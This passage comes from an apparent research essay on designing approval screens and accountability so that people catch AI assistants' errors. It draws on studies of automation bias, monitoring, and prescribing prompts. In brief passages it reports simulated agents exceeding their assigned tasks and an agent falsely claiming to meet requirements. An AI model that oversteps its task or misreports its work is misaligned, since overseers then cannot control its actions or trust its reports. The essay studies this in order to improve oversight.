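Better displays also take more time. Going by the median times, a clerk with two hundred payments a day would spend nearly an hour longer with the consequence statement than with the plain prompt. The volunteers also refused 17 of 120 safe requests with the statement, compared with 10 with the plain prompt. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. A clerk who sees one fraud a year has much less reason to be, so the study cannot show how many unsafe payments would get through at the company. It would make sense to keep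 the full card for payments with a warning sign, such as a recent change of account, and to use a one-line statement for the rest.

### Approving without reading

None of these displays helps someone who clicks without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, but Anthropic also reports that they reject 39% of its plans. Plans describe what the user is about to get, and users probably see far fewer of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want something slightly different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the display. Still, it suggests that people who approve nearly every prompt have not stopped reading altogether.

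According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The record of such a session contains no human decisions about individual steps, and it should be labeled that way. Marking a step "approved" because a setting approved everything would mislead an investigator.

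People report being more careful than the behavioural data suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Reports of careful reading may not mean much, since Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they encountered, though the two studies covered different people. In the full survey, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or steps, but the answers do not show how closely.

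Of those 107 respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem willing to check riskier requests more carefully when the prompt shows the risk, but often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often people review such requests successfully.

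Setting rules in advance might help people avoid fatigue. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software, and registered the main analysis before collecting the data. All of them supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those an AI model referred to them. The remaining participants first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

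The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided on every action was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The gap between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

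Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. They then approved 133 of the agent's 199 requests to take actions beyond the task. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

The study has some weaknesses. Yan later enlarged the rule-writing group without random assignment, although the original random sample, with 16 rule-writers, showed a similar gap of 25 points. Some approvals may also have been sensible. The agent asked 31 rule-writers about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed to it, as many travellers would. But participants approved 24 of the 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

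Every prompt in Yan's study described the action in plain language, so readable wording alone was not enough. If the invoice company's rule were to ask the clerk about changed accounts, the decision would still fall to someone on their 63rd approval of the day. Blocking the payment until somebody records a phone call would mean the clerk doesn't have to make that decision.

### Summaries written by AI

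A company that makes two hundred payments a day cannot have people write the statements and cards, so software will write them, probably including a language model. "Supplier verified" was already such a summary, and it left out that the second agent had checked only the name.

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. Their own experiment with volunteers used only correct consequence statements. They call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and counts how many they catch. Nobody seems to have published such a study yet for traces of agent actions.

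They did separately test how often their monitoring software caught violations. Out of 120, it raised an alert for 107, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for six. With part of the log missing, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A missed violation is worse for the reader than a blank card, because the screen shows an ordinary statement with no sign that it is incomplete.

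The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest to showing what happens when a summary repeats an agent's mistakes. The researchers based the ticks and crosses on the agent's own account, so readers saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet a requirement. A language model that summarised the same trace without other evidence would probably repeat the error, and it would also miss anything the agent had left out of its written reasoning. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence, but did not test the ticks separately from the rest of the display.

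In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of respondents said they already use another tool or agent to check an AI's work. But a checker that reads only the first agent's account can miss the same errors as a person who reads only that account. In the pizza task, such a checker would have read that the cart held three items.

The company can avoid some of these errors by using a template instead of a language model to write the facts. The template can fill in the statement of effect with the amount, the payee and the last digits of the account from the tool gateway's log, and the age of the account from the supplier file. The model can then do what a template cannot, such as finding the emailed change request from two days earlier, and put a link to the original entry beside each claim. The card should label that part as AI-written. It should also use different marks for "passed" and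 "not checked", because a reader in a hurry will assume that a check passed if there is no red cross.

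## Ways to show users that they are accountable, and what each has done

A clerk may not look at the changed account number even when a good approval card displays it. Managers who want more care at that moment can try one of five main ways to make accountability visible. All five predate AI assistants, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary work such as prescribing antibiotics or serving in a restaurant.

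| Device | What the clerk would see | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Named approval | "Approve as A. Brandt", beside the clerk's photo | People take more care when others can link an action to them |
| Notice of recording | "The company records this decision and how long you took" | A careless approval could come to light |
| Written reason | A box asking why the money should go to a new account | The clerk has to look for a reason and may find that there isn't one |
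| Review of a sample | "A supervisor reviews ten approvals a day" | The clerk may have to defend any of them |
| Figures shown to peers or managers | "You recorded a phone call for 60% of changed accounts; the best clerks did so for 95%" | Most people want to compare well with their colleagues |

### Names, logs and audit notices on the screen

*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) tested several such cues on 318 employees of a large private university in the United States. The employees used a records system that covers about 1.54 million people and gives staff wide access so that they can help any student. Each participant read a short story about someone who opened a record against university policy, then saw four versions of the system's login screen. For each version, they said how accountable it would make them feel and how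 likely they would be to do what the person in the story did.

The screens combined four cues in different ways. The participant's own name and ID photo raised felt accountability by 0.79 points on a scale with a range of 18. A log of the user's activity raised it by 1.21 points, signs that the university audits users by 1.12, and a list of colleagues who were online by 0.32. All four effects were statistically significant.

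It is less clear whether these cues would change behaviour much. Intention to break the policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.187 points lower for each extra point of felt accountability. Together the four cues raised felt accountability by about 3.4 points, which implies a drop in intention of about 0.6 points, though the cues may also have affected intention in other ways. Vance and colleagues call the effect very large, but they base this on multiplying 0.187 by a range of 32 points, about nine times the change the cues produced.

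The participants were also reporting intentions, and labels on the screens drew their attention to which cues were present, whereas someone who sees their own photo beside two hundred payments a day will probably stop noticing it. The story was about a deliberate violation, unlike the clerk's mistake. The most useful result for a designer is that signs that the organisation keeps and examines a record had more effect than the user's name and face. A named approval is therefore probably weak if nothing on the screen suggests that anyone will read it.

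### What happens when an employer monitors the work

Hand-washing in hospitals is a good test of monitoring because staff know what they should do and often fail to do it. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges that logged their use of sanitiser dispensers. Use rose sharply when the monitoring began. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that more than 5,200 staff wore the badges, and that use kept rising until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it had fallen back to the first month's level, still well above the level before the badges.

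Some units later stopped tracking individuals, although the dispensers kept counting. Hand-washing in those units fell below its pre-monitoring level. The researchers suspect that three years of being watched had crowded out the staff's own motivation. That may be right, but managers who dropped the monitoring may also have lost interest in hygiene, and their staff would notice that too.

The units that already had better habits gained more from the badges than the others did, so monitoring may help a company's most careless department less than its more careful ones.

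Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants that adopted a more direct form of surveillance, software that looked for signs of theft in the sales records. In the most common scheme, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink from the paid bill to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing, and pockets the difference. The software named suspects in a weekly report to the manager. It flagged only blatant cases, worth an average of $108 a week per restaurant.

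Detected theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%, after a restaurant adopted the software. The researchers could measure this because the vendor also ran the software on old sales data that managers never saw. The vendor's installation schedule determined which restaurants went first, so the comparison between early and late adopters is fairly convincing even without randomisation. Few managers dismissed anyone. Most either announced the system or let staff hear about it in conversation, and the improvement came mainly from existing staff changing their behaviour. The published version of *Cleaning House* repeats this conclusion in its abstract.

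Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, over a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that the software may have deterred a lot of theft it could not detect, or that waiters who had lost their income from stealing may have worked harder for tips. The second explanation would not apply to a clerk on a fixed salary, who earns nothing extra by checking more carefully.

Police body cameras record far more than a badge or a sales log does. In Washington, D.C., researchers randomly assigned more than two thousand officers to wear a camera or not. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock reported in 2019 that the cameras had no statistically significant effect on documented uses of force or public complaints. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, which may have hidden some of the effect, but a trial with that many officers should still have detected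 a large effect.

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less intrusive. A company that adds a recording notice to every approval screen should therefore expect some added stress for its staff and should not assume that their decisions will improve.

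### A required written reason

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although viruses usually cause these illnesses and antibiotics do not help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a prompt that American researchers designed to discourage this. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason in the clinician's own words. It warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician gave no reason, the note "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record instead. The request disappeared if the clinician cancelled the order.

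The first trial found no clear effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to different combinations of the prompt, a list of alternative treatments, and emails comparing them with their peers. During the trial year, the 14 clinicians with the prompt prescribed antibiotics in 4.7% of visits where guidelines advised against them, compared with 5.9% for the 14 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt might have more than halved the odds of an inappropriate prescription or more than doubled them.

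Inappropriate prescribing fell in both groups. Across all 28 clinicians, it fell from 24.7% of these visits in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it. Among ten doctors at the same clinic who had not joined the trial, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues suggest that the participants changed because they knew researchers were counting their prescriptions, which is an observer effect, or Hawthorne effect. If so, being observed caused most of the drop and left little room for the prompt to reduce the rate further.

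This is encouraging for visible accountability, but the participants had volunteered, completed a short course on the guidelines, and received up to $300 a month for taking part. Any of these could explain part of the difference. The researchers also checked whether the clinicians had become too reluctant to prescribe. They found eight patients, spread evenly across the groups, who might have benefited from an antibiotic at the first visit. None died or had a long hospital stay.

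The larger trial followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. The researchers randomised whole practices so that colleagues in the same building got the same prompts. The figures below show how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics when they should not have.

| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Extra reduction compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
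| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| List of alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (-0.1 to 7.8) |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 points in practices with the written-reason prompt, but it also fell by 11 points in practices without any of the three devices, so the prompt accounts for about 7. A manager who introduced the prompt everywhere at once would probably have credited it with all 18. The 11 points may include another observer effect, since the control clinicians also knew they were in a study.

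Seven points is a substantial effect, and it is the best evidence that any of the five devices changes decisions in real work. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from accountability, because the alert reminded clinicians of the guideline, made their reasons visible to colleagues, and made the discouraged choice more laborious than the recommended one. Persell and colleagues list all three in the trial's protocol as reasons the alert might work, but the trial tested them only together. In *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of 17 studies, Wang and Groene (2020) classify the written reason as a change in effort. A similar text box whose answers no colleague would read might provide much of the benefit or hardly any of it.

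Clinicians could have avoided the prompt by entering a different diagnosis, one for which antibiotics are acceptable. The pilot tested for this and found no sign of it. A finance department should check for the same workaround, because a clerk could avoid a question about changed accounts by recording the change as a spelling correction.

The effect faded after the prompts stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for another 12 months after the researchers had switched off all the interventions. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the written-reason group, while it continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, a change of 6.5 points, for which Healio's *Long-term interventions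 needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives an interval from 4.2 to 8.8. The clinicians had apparently been responding to the prompt rather than learning a new habit, so a company that uses one should plan to keep it.

### Review of a sample of decisions

A supervisor can choose some approvals at random and ask the clerk to explain them. There is little direct evidence that this works. The signs of auditing in the university study are similar, but they changed only what people said they would do. Pierce and colleagues cite a field experiment in call centres by Nagin and colleagues (2002), in which a higher risk of an audit led some workers to invent fewer donations. Inventing a donation is deliberate, so this is again evidence about deterrence.

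Reviewing a sample of payments is nearly useless to the invoice company as a way to catch a rare fraud. If the supervisor reviews ten of the day's two hundred payments, the fraudulent invoice has only a 5% chance of being selected. Even if the supervisor selects it, the bank's cut-off might already have passed.

It works much better against a habit. If the clerk approves 20 payments a day without looking at them, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The supervisor would therefore pick at least one on about two days out of three, and almost certainly at least one over a week. This helps only if the supervisor can recognise an unread approval, which depends on the record. A sound invoice approved unread looks the same as one the clerk checked, unless the clerk had to do something that leaves a trace, such as recording a phone call.

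A purely random sample also wastes most of the clerk's explanations on payments that don't need them. If five suppliers a week change their bank details, the supervisor could review all five and choose the rest of the sample at random. The random part is still necessary because the clerk would otherwise soon learn which payments the supervisor never asks about.

### Figures shown to peers or managers

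In the antibiotic trials, one group of clinicians received regular emails showing their own rate of inappropriate prescribing and the rate of the best tenth of their colleagues. Each email included either "You are a top performer" or "You are not a top performer". The researchers used the best tenth as the benchmark rather than the average because people who learn that they are already better than average may relax.

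This reduced inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 points more than in the control group, slightly less than the written reason did, but more of the effect lasted. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the rate in this group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% in the year after the emails stopped, and was still significantly below the control group's. The researchers thought that clinicians might quickly notice a missing prompt but not a missing email. They also suggested that the clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Hand-washing fell after the badges came off, so comparing or counting individuals does not always create a lasting habit.

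Most peer comparisons achieve less than this one did. Tang, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, combined 116 trials in which health workers learned what other people did or thought. The average improvement was 0.08 standard deviations, which would raise the share of staff following a guideline from 50% to about 54%. Peer comparison alone achieved 0.05, but combined with a prompt at the time and place of the work it achieved 0.33, which would raise the share from 50% to about 65%. The larger figure comes from only five comparisons and the trials varied a great deal, so the combination is worth trying but might not work.

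One trial in Wang and Groene's review had a similar result. Doctors received a list of patients who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had to choose whether to prescribe it and justify their choice. Prescribing rose by 4.1 points compared with usual care (interval -0.8 to 13.1). When the doctors also saw how they compared with their peers, it rose by 5.8 points (interval 0.9 to 13.5). Only the second increase was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the trial cannot show that the comparison added anything.

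*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), a review of randomised trials in children, also found more consistent results for accountability and performance feedback than for communication training or digital tools used alone. The medical evidence therefore decently supports both the written reason and the peer figures, at least for prescribing.

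A finance department would need to choose a figure that clearly separates good work from mistakes. The antibiotic emails used such a figure, because a clinician who prescribed antibiotics for a cold had nearly always made a mistake. The share of changed accounts for which a clerk recorded a phone call would work similarly. The number of overrides is a poor measure because it mixes good catches with needless refusals, and showing managers how often someone follows the AI can create other problems. Approval times are also a bad choice, especially if the company has promised not to use them for appraisal.

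### Why the results differ

The methods that changed behaviour most each targeted a single action that people already knew to be right. Nurses know they should wash their hands, doctors know that antibiotics do not cure colds, and waiters know they should not steal. The methods gave them a reason to act on what they knew. Software could also count the action, so people had grounds to believe that someone would notice.

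Checking an AI's recommendation is usually a different kind of task. The clerk who approved the invoice had no temptation to resist and did not realise there was anything to check. Telling the clerk "you are accountable for this decision" resembles the general performance monitoring in Ravid and colleagues' meta-analysis, which showed no benefit on average. It would be closer to the hand-washing badges to tell the clerk that the supplier's account has changed and that the company will look for a record of the phone call. The company can often turn checking a recommendation into a task like hand-washing by working out which check would have exposed the error and making people answerable for that check.

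Timing probably also matters. The antibiotic prompt appeared while the clinician was placing the order and could still cancel it. A body camera gives an officer no information during a confrontation, and the footage matters only if something goes wrong and somebody watches it. The cameras may also have added little because officers in a large city already expect bystanders to film them. The Chicago pilot was similarly limited because prescribing had fallen so low in every group that no intervention could have lowered it much further.

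A study's length also affects its result. Pierce and colleagues followed the effect on theft for about three months and found that it grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. If the hand-washing study had ended after a year and a half, it would have shown a gain that was still rising, because the decline began only after the 20th month, far longer than a typical laboratory experiment lasts.

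None of these workplace studies measured whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. The main measure in the antibiotic trials covered only visits at which the guideline advised against a prescription, so a clinician who prescribed less often across the board would have scored well. That measure is fair when one choice is almost always wrong. But with an AI assistant that is usually right, an accountability device that made clerks reject more invoices overall would stop some frauds and also hold up a great many valid invoices.

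### When one answer takes more work than the other

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do with individual migrants' cases. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained under freedom of information law. According to the newspaper, officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, while those who accept one only have to click a button and confirm that other systems are up to date. The Home Office describes the tool as rules-based rather than AI and says that a person remains responsible for each decision.

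A rule like this makes acceptance the easier choice, though it does not prove that officials accepted bad recommendations. There is experimental evidence that the difference in effort matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one. Those participants made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect.

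Typing one number is a very small burden, and a written explanation is a larger one. A simple model shows why small burdens can matter. Suppose the clerk cares only about their own time. Let L be the trouble that a bad payment will cause the clerk later, D the trouble caused by holding up a sound one, and w the extra work of rejecting. If the clerk thinks that the payment is bad with probability p, rejecting is worthwhile when

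p × L > (1 − p) × D + w, or p > (D + w) / (L + D).

Suppose a bad payment takes the clerk 60 minutes of interviews and corrections, and a needless delay takes 3 minutes. To save time on average, the clerk rejects any payment that seems more than 4.8% likely to be bad (3/63). If every rejection also needs a five-minute explanation, the threshold rises to 12.7% (8/63). The clerk then approves a payment that seems 10% likely to be fraudulent, despite having the same doubts, because rejecting it would take more time on average.

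The antibiotic prompt also added work to only one choice, and it improved decisions. That choice was nearly always wrong, whereas the Home Office's rule adds work to rejecting a recommendation, which is the right choice whenever the recommendation is wrong. A designer who wants to make one choice harder should therefore be able to explain why that choice is usually a mistake. "The AI is usually right" is a weak argument, because the person is there for the cases in which the AI is wrong.

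Asking for a reason only when the clerk overrides the assistant minimizes typing and gives the company useful information about the assistant's errors, but it has the same drawback as the Home Office's rule. Requiring a reason that takes five minutes to write for both answers would restore the 4.8% threshold, because both would take the same extra work. For two hundred payments a day, however, writing the reasons would take nearly 17 hours. The company could instead require a reason for both answers only on the few payments with a warning sign. For ten such payments a day, that would take 50 minutes.

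It can also make the cautious answer easier. A button labelled "Hold for a phone call" could stop the payment with one click, notify whoever makes the call, and fill in the reason automatically. The company can ask the clerk for more detail about the suspicion later, when the answer no longer affects whether the payment goes out.

### Who should do the reviewing

In the antibiotic trials, the expected readers were other clinicians, who could tell a good medical reason from an excuse. In the restaurants, software found the suspicious transactions and a manager decided what to do about them. A company with an AI purchasing assistant could also have another AI system judge the clerk's decisions. That system could examine all two hundred payments a day, while a supervisor might manage ten.

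Professional tennis offers field evidence on how people respond when a machine checks their decisions. Since 2006, players at top tournaments have been able to challenge line calls, which a camera system called Hawk-Eye then confirms or overrules. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues found in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024) that umpires made fewer mistakes overall after the system arrived. They also called more balls in, which led to fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" stops the rally, so having it overturned in front of a crowd is probably more embarrassing than having a wrong "in" overturned.

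Machine review improved accuracy but also changed which mistakes people made, and a company should expect something similar. If the reviewing system mostly flags bad payments that clerks let through, they will hold up more good ones, and if it mostly flags delays, they will let more bad ones through. The tennis study did not compare Hawk-Eye with an equally accurate human reviewer, though, so it cannot show whether people respond to the machine itself or to the near certainty that a challenge will expose their error. Hawk-Eye's results also appear in public within seconds, but a clerk who receives a private report at the end of the month may hardly react to it.

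An AI reviewer of payments would be less reliable than Hawk-Eye, which measures where the ball landed. If the reviewer read the same supplier file as the purchasing assistant, it would find the fraudster's account number there and mark the clerk's approval as correct. A clerk who had held the payment to make a phone call would look slow and overcautious. Clerks who knew how the reviewer worked would learn that agreeing with the assistant is the safest way to get a good report, which would defeat the purpose of having them check its recommendations.

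The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the assistant did not supply, such as the account number on the supplier's earlier payments or the company's phone records. Software can check every payment against these records and pass any mismatches to a person, who can ask the clerk what happened. A reviewing system that wrongly questioned 1% of sound payments would send the clerk about two unfounded queries every working day. A clerk who can't get a person to withdraw them will soon stop taking the justified queries seriously.

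It also matters who reviews the decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor did. Sceptics detected more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. A supervisor who championed buying the assistant may be the wrong person to review the clerk's decisions about its recommendations, especially if the clerk knows which answer the supervisor wants.

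## Whether accountable people check AI advice more carefully

A clerk who knows which answer the supervisor wants can give it without checking anything. Psychologists have studied this weakness of accountability for decades, mostly by asking people to justify a judgement to someone else. In a smaller group of experiments, people also had an automated aid that gave wrong advice at moments the researchers had chosen. These experiments can show whether accountable people catch more errors, which the trials of written reasons for prescribing antibiotics could not.

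### When accountability should improve thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if this person is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about how people reached their judgement. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

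These conditions matter because they rule out shortcuts. People who know their audience's opinion can adopt it, which takes far less effort than weighing the evidence. People who have already committed themselves can put their effort into defending what they did. Someone who can do neither has to imagine what a critic might object to, and may find the weak point before the critic does.

Experienced professionals take these shortcuts too. In an experiment described in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

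The argument for judging people by their process is that results reveal little about how they work. A careful clerk can approve a fraudulent payment, and a careless one can go years without encountering fraud. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss whether to judge intelligence analysts by process or results and find problems with both. People who answer only for results may manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. People who answer only for their process may concentrate on looking rigorous. A clerk required to confirm account details by phone could call the number in a forged email, and the fraudster would confirm them. *Process Versus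 Outcome Accountability* describes experimental support for process accountability and points out what that research overlooks.

The theory makes fairly specific predictions for the invoice clerk:

| Condition | What probably happens now | What should work better |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk knows in advance | The clerk reads "Supplier verified" and then sees a button with their own name on it | A notice of review appears before the recommendation |
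| The reviewer's view is unknown | The manager chose the assistant and wants suppliers paid on time | Someone with no stake in the assistant reviews both approvals and rejections |
| The reviewer judges the process | The clerk has to explain only payments that went wrong | The reviewer asks what the clerk checked, including on payments that went well |
| The reviewer is well informed | The reviewer sees the same summary as the clerk | The reviewer also sees the supplier's earlier payments |

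The hardest condition to meet is that people don't know the views of whoever will judge them. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that in many real jobs people know exactly who will judge them. A company can't hide the manager's opinions, but it can avoid announcing that it expects clerks to follow the assistant 95% of the time.

Even if all four conditions were met, the screen would not show the age of the account number. Accountability would help here only if it made the clerk suspicious enough to open the supplier file.

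### How often people follow a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured how an aid affects people's attention. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

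The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall because the aid was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. Similarly, removing a good AI assistant from a company might cause more mistakes than it prevents, so the company needs a way to catch the assistant's errors while still using it.

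Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Accountability is therefore a plausible remedy, though students may have come to see the aid this way only after following it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to check the AI's advice. Accountability may therefore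 look more effective in such experiments than it would with a clerk who already expects consequences for a bad payment.

### Students who had to justify their performance

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with a similar flight simulation, telling different students that they would have to justify different parts of their performance. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Having to justify response times or how well they tracked the moving target did not have the same benefit. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, summarises the main result as fewer omission and commission errors and better overall task performance.

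This is the best evidence that expecting to explain themselves can make people check an automated aid. The drop in omission errors is especially encouraging because the clerk's worst mistake was missing something the assistant had not flagged. Accountable students had a reason to keep looking at the gauges when the aid gave no alert.

The experiment also shows that people need to be held accountable for the right thing. For the invoice clerk, that is confirming the account rather than approving invoices quickly.

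But the students worked in a single laboratory session, during which the aid made several errors. A clerk may see thousands of legitimate payments before a fraudulent one, and may go weeks without anyone asking for an explanation. The result shows that accountability can work, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in the sixth month of ordinary work.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But a fuller 1998 account of the pilot experiment reported that assigning accountability to pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The difference appeared only when the researchers regrouped them by how accountable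 the pilots said they felt.

This second comparison is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 pilots are careful by temperament and miss one error each, while 20 others are less careful and miss three each. The researchers tell half of each type that they will have to justify their decisions, and this has no effect. The pilots who were told and the pilots who weren't both miss an average of two errors. But if the careful pilots feel accountable whatever they are told, and the others don't, grouping the pilots by whether they feel accountable gives averages of one and three. Accountability then appears to have prevented two-thirds of the errors, although it prevented none.

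Checking may also make people feel accountable, since a pilot who has verified every warning can comfortably claim to be accountable. The correlation between feeling accountable and checking is therefore weak support for hiring or training people who feel accountable, and even weaker support for a notice meant to make people feel that way.

Commercial pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and their own lives depend on their decisions. A researcher's request for an explanation probably adds little to that, so the lack of a significant effect from the assigned accountability doesn't prove that accountability is useless. The invoice clerk has a job to protect but makes many routine decisions that nobody ever mentions, and so falls somewhere between the students and the pilots.

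The pilots' explanations of their decisions were also unreliable, because they tended to remember expected cues that had not been present. A clerk interviewed a week after the fraud might likewise sincerely remember seeing the supplier's usual account number. A reviewer who asks about the process should therefore compare the answer with the stored copy of the screen.

### When the interface leaves nothing to decide

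An interface's design can weaken users' feeling of responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six actions in each situation. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

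Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Those three groups did not differ significantly, so one real alternative seems to have been enough to make people feel more responsible. Participants with one action could also have rejected it, but people in all groups rarely rejected every available action. Faas and colleagues suggest that this was because doing so could not save the drone.

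A clerk with only "Approve" and "Reject" may feel much the same, because rejecting a genuine supplier's invoice does not get it paid. A button to hold the payment until someone makes a phone call would give the clerk an alternative that solves the problem, and would probably strengthen the clerk's sense of responsibility more than putting a name on the approval button.

That would not necessarily improve checking. In the drone study, the people who felt least responsible made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI had removed every wrong action. If the AI had sometimes removed the right action, people using the same interface could not have corrected it. Cummings warns that interfaces can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and the consequences of their actions. Her main examples are weapons, but a list of two hundred payments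 might have a similar but milder effect.

### Why a reminder is not enough

Many approval screens tell users to check the AI's work. Skitka's report includes a test of this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

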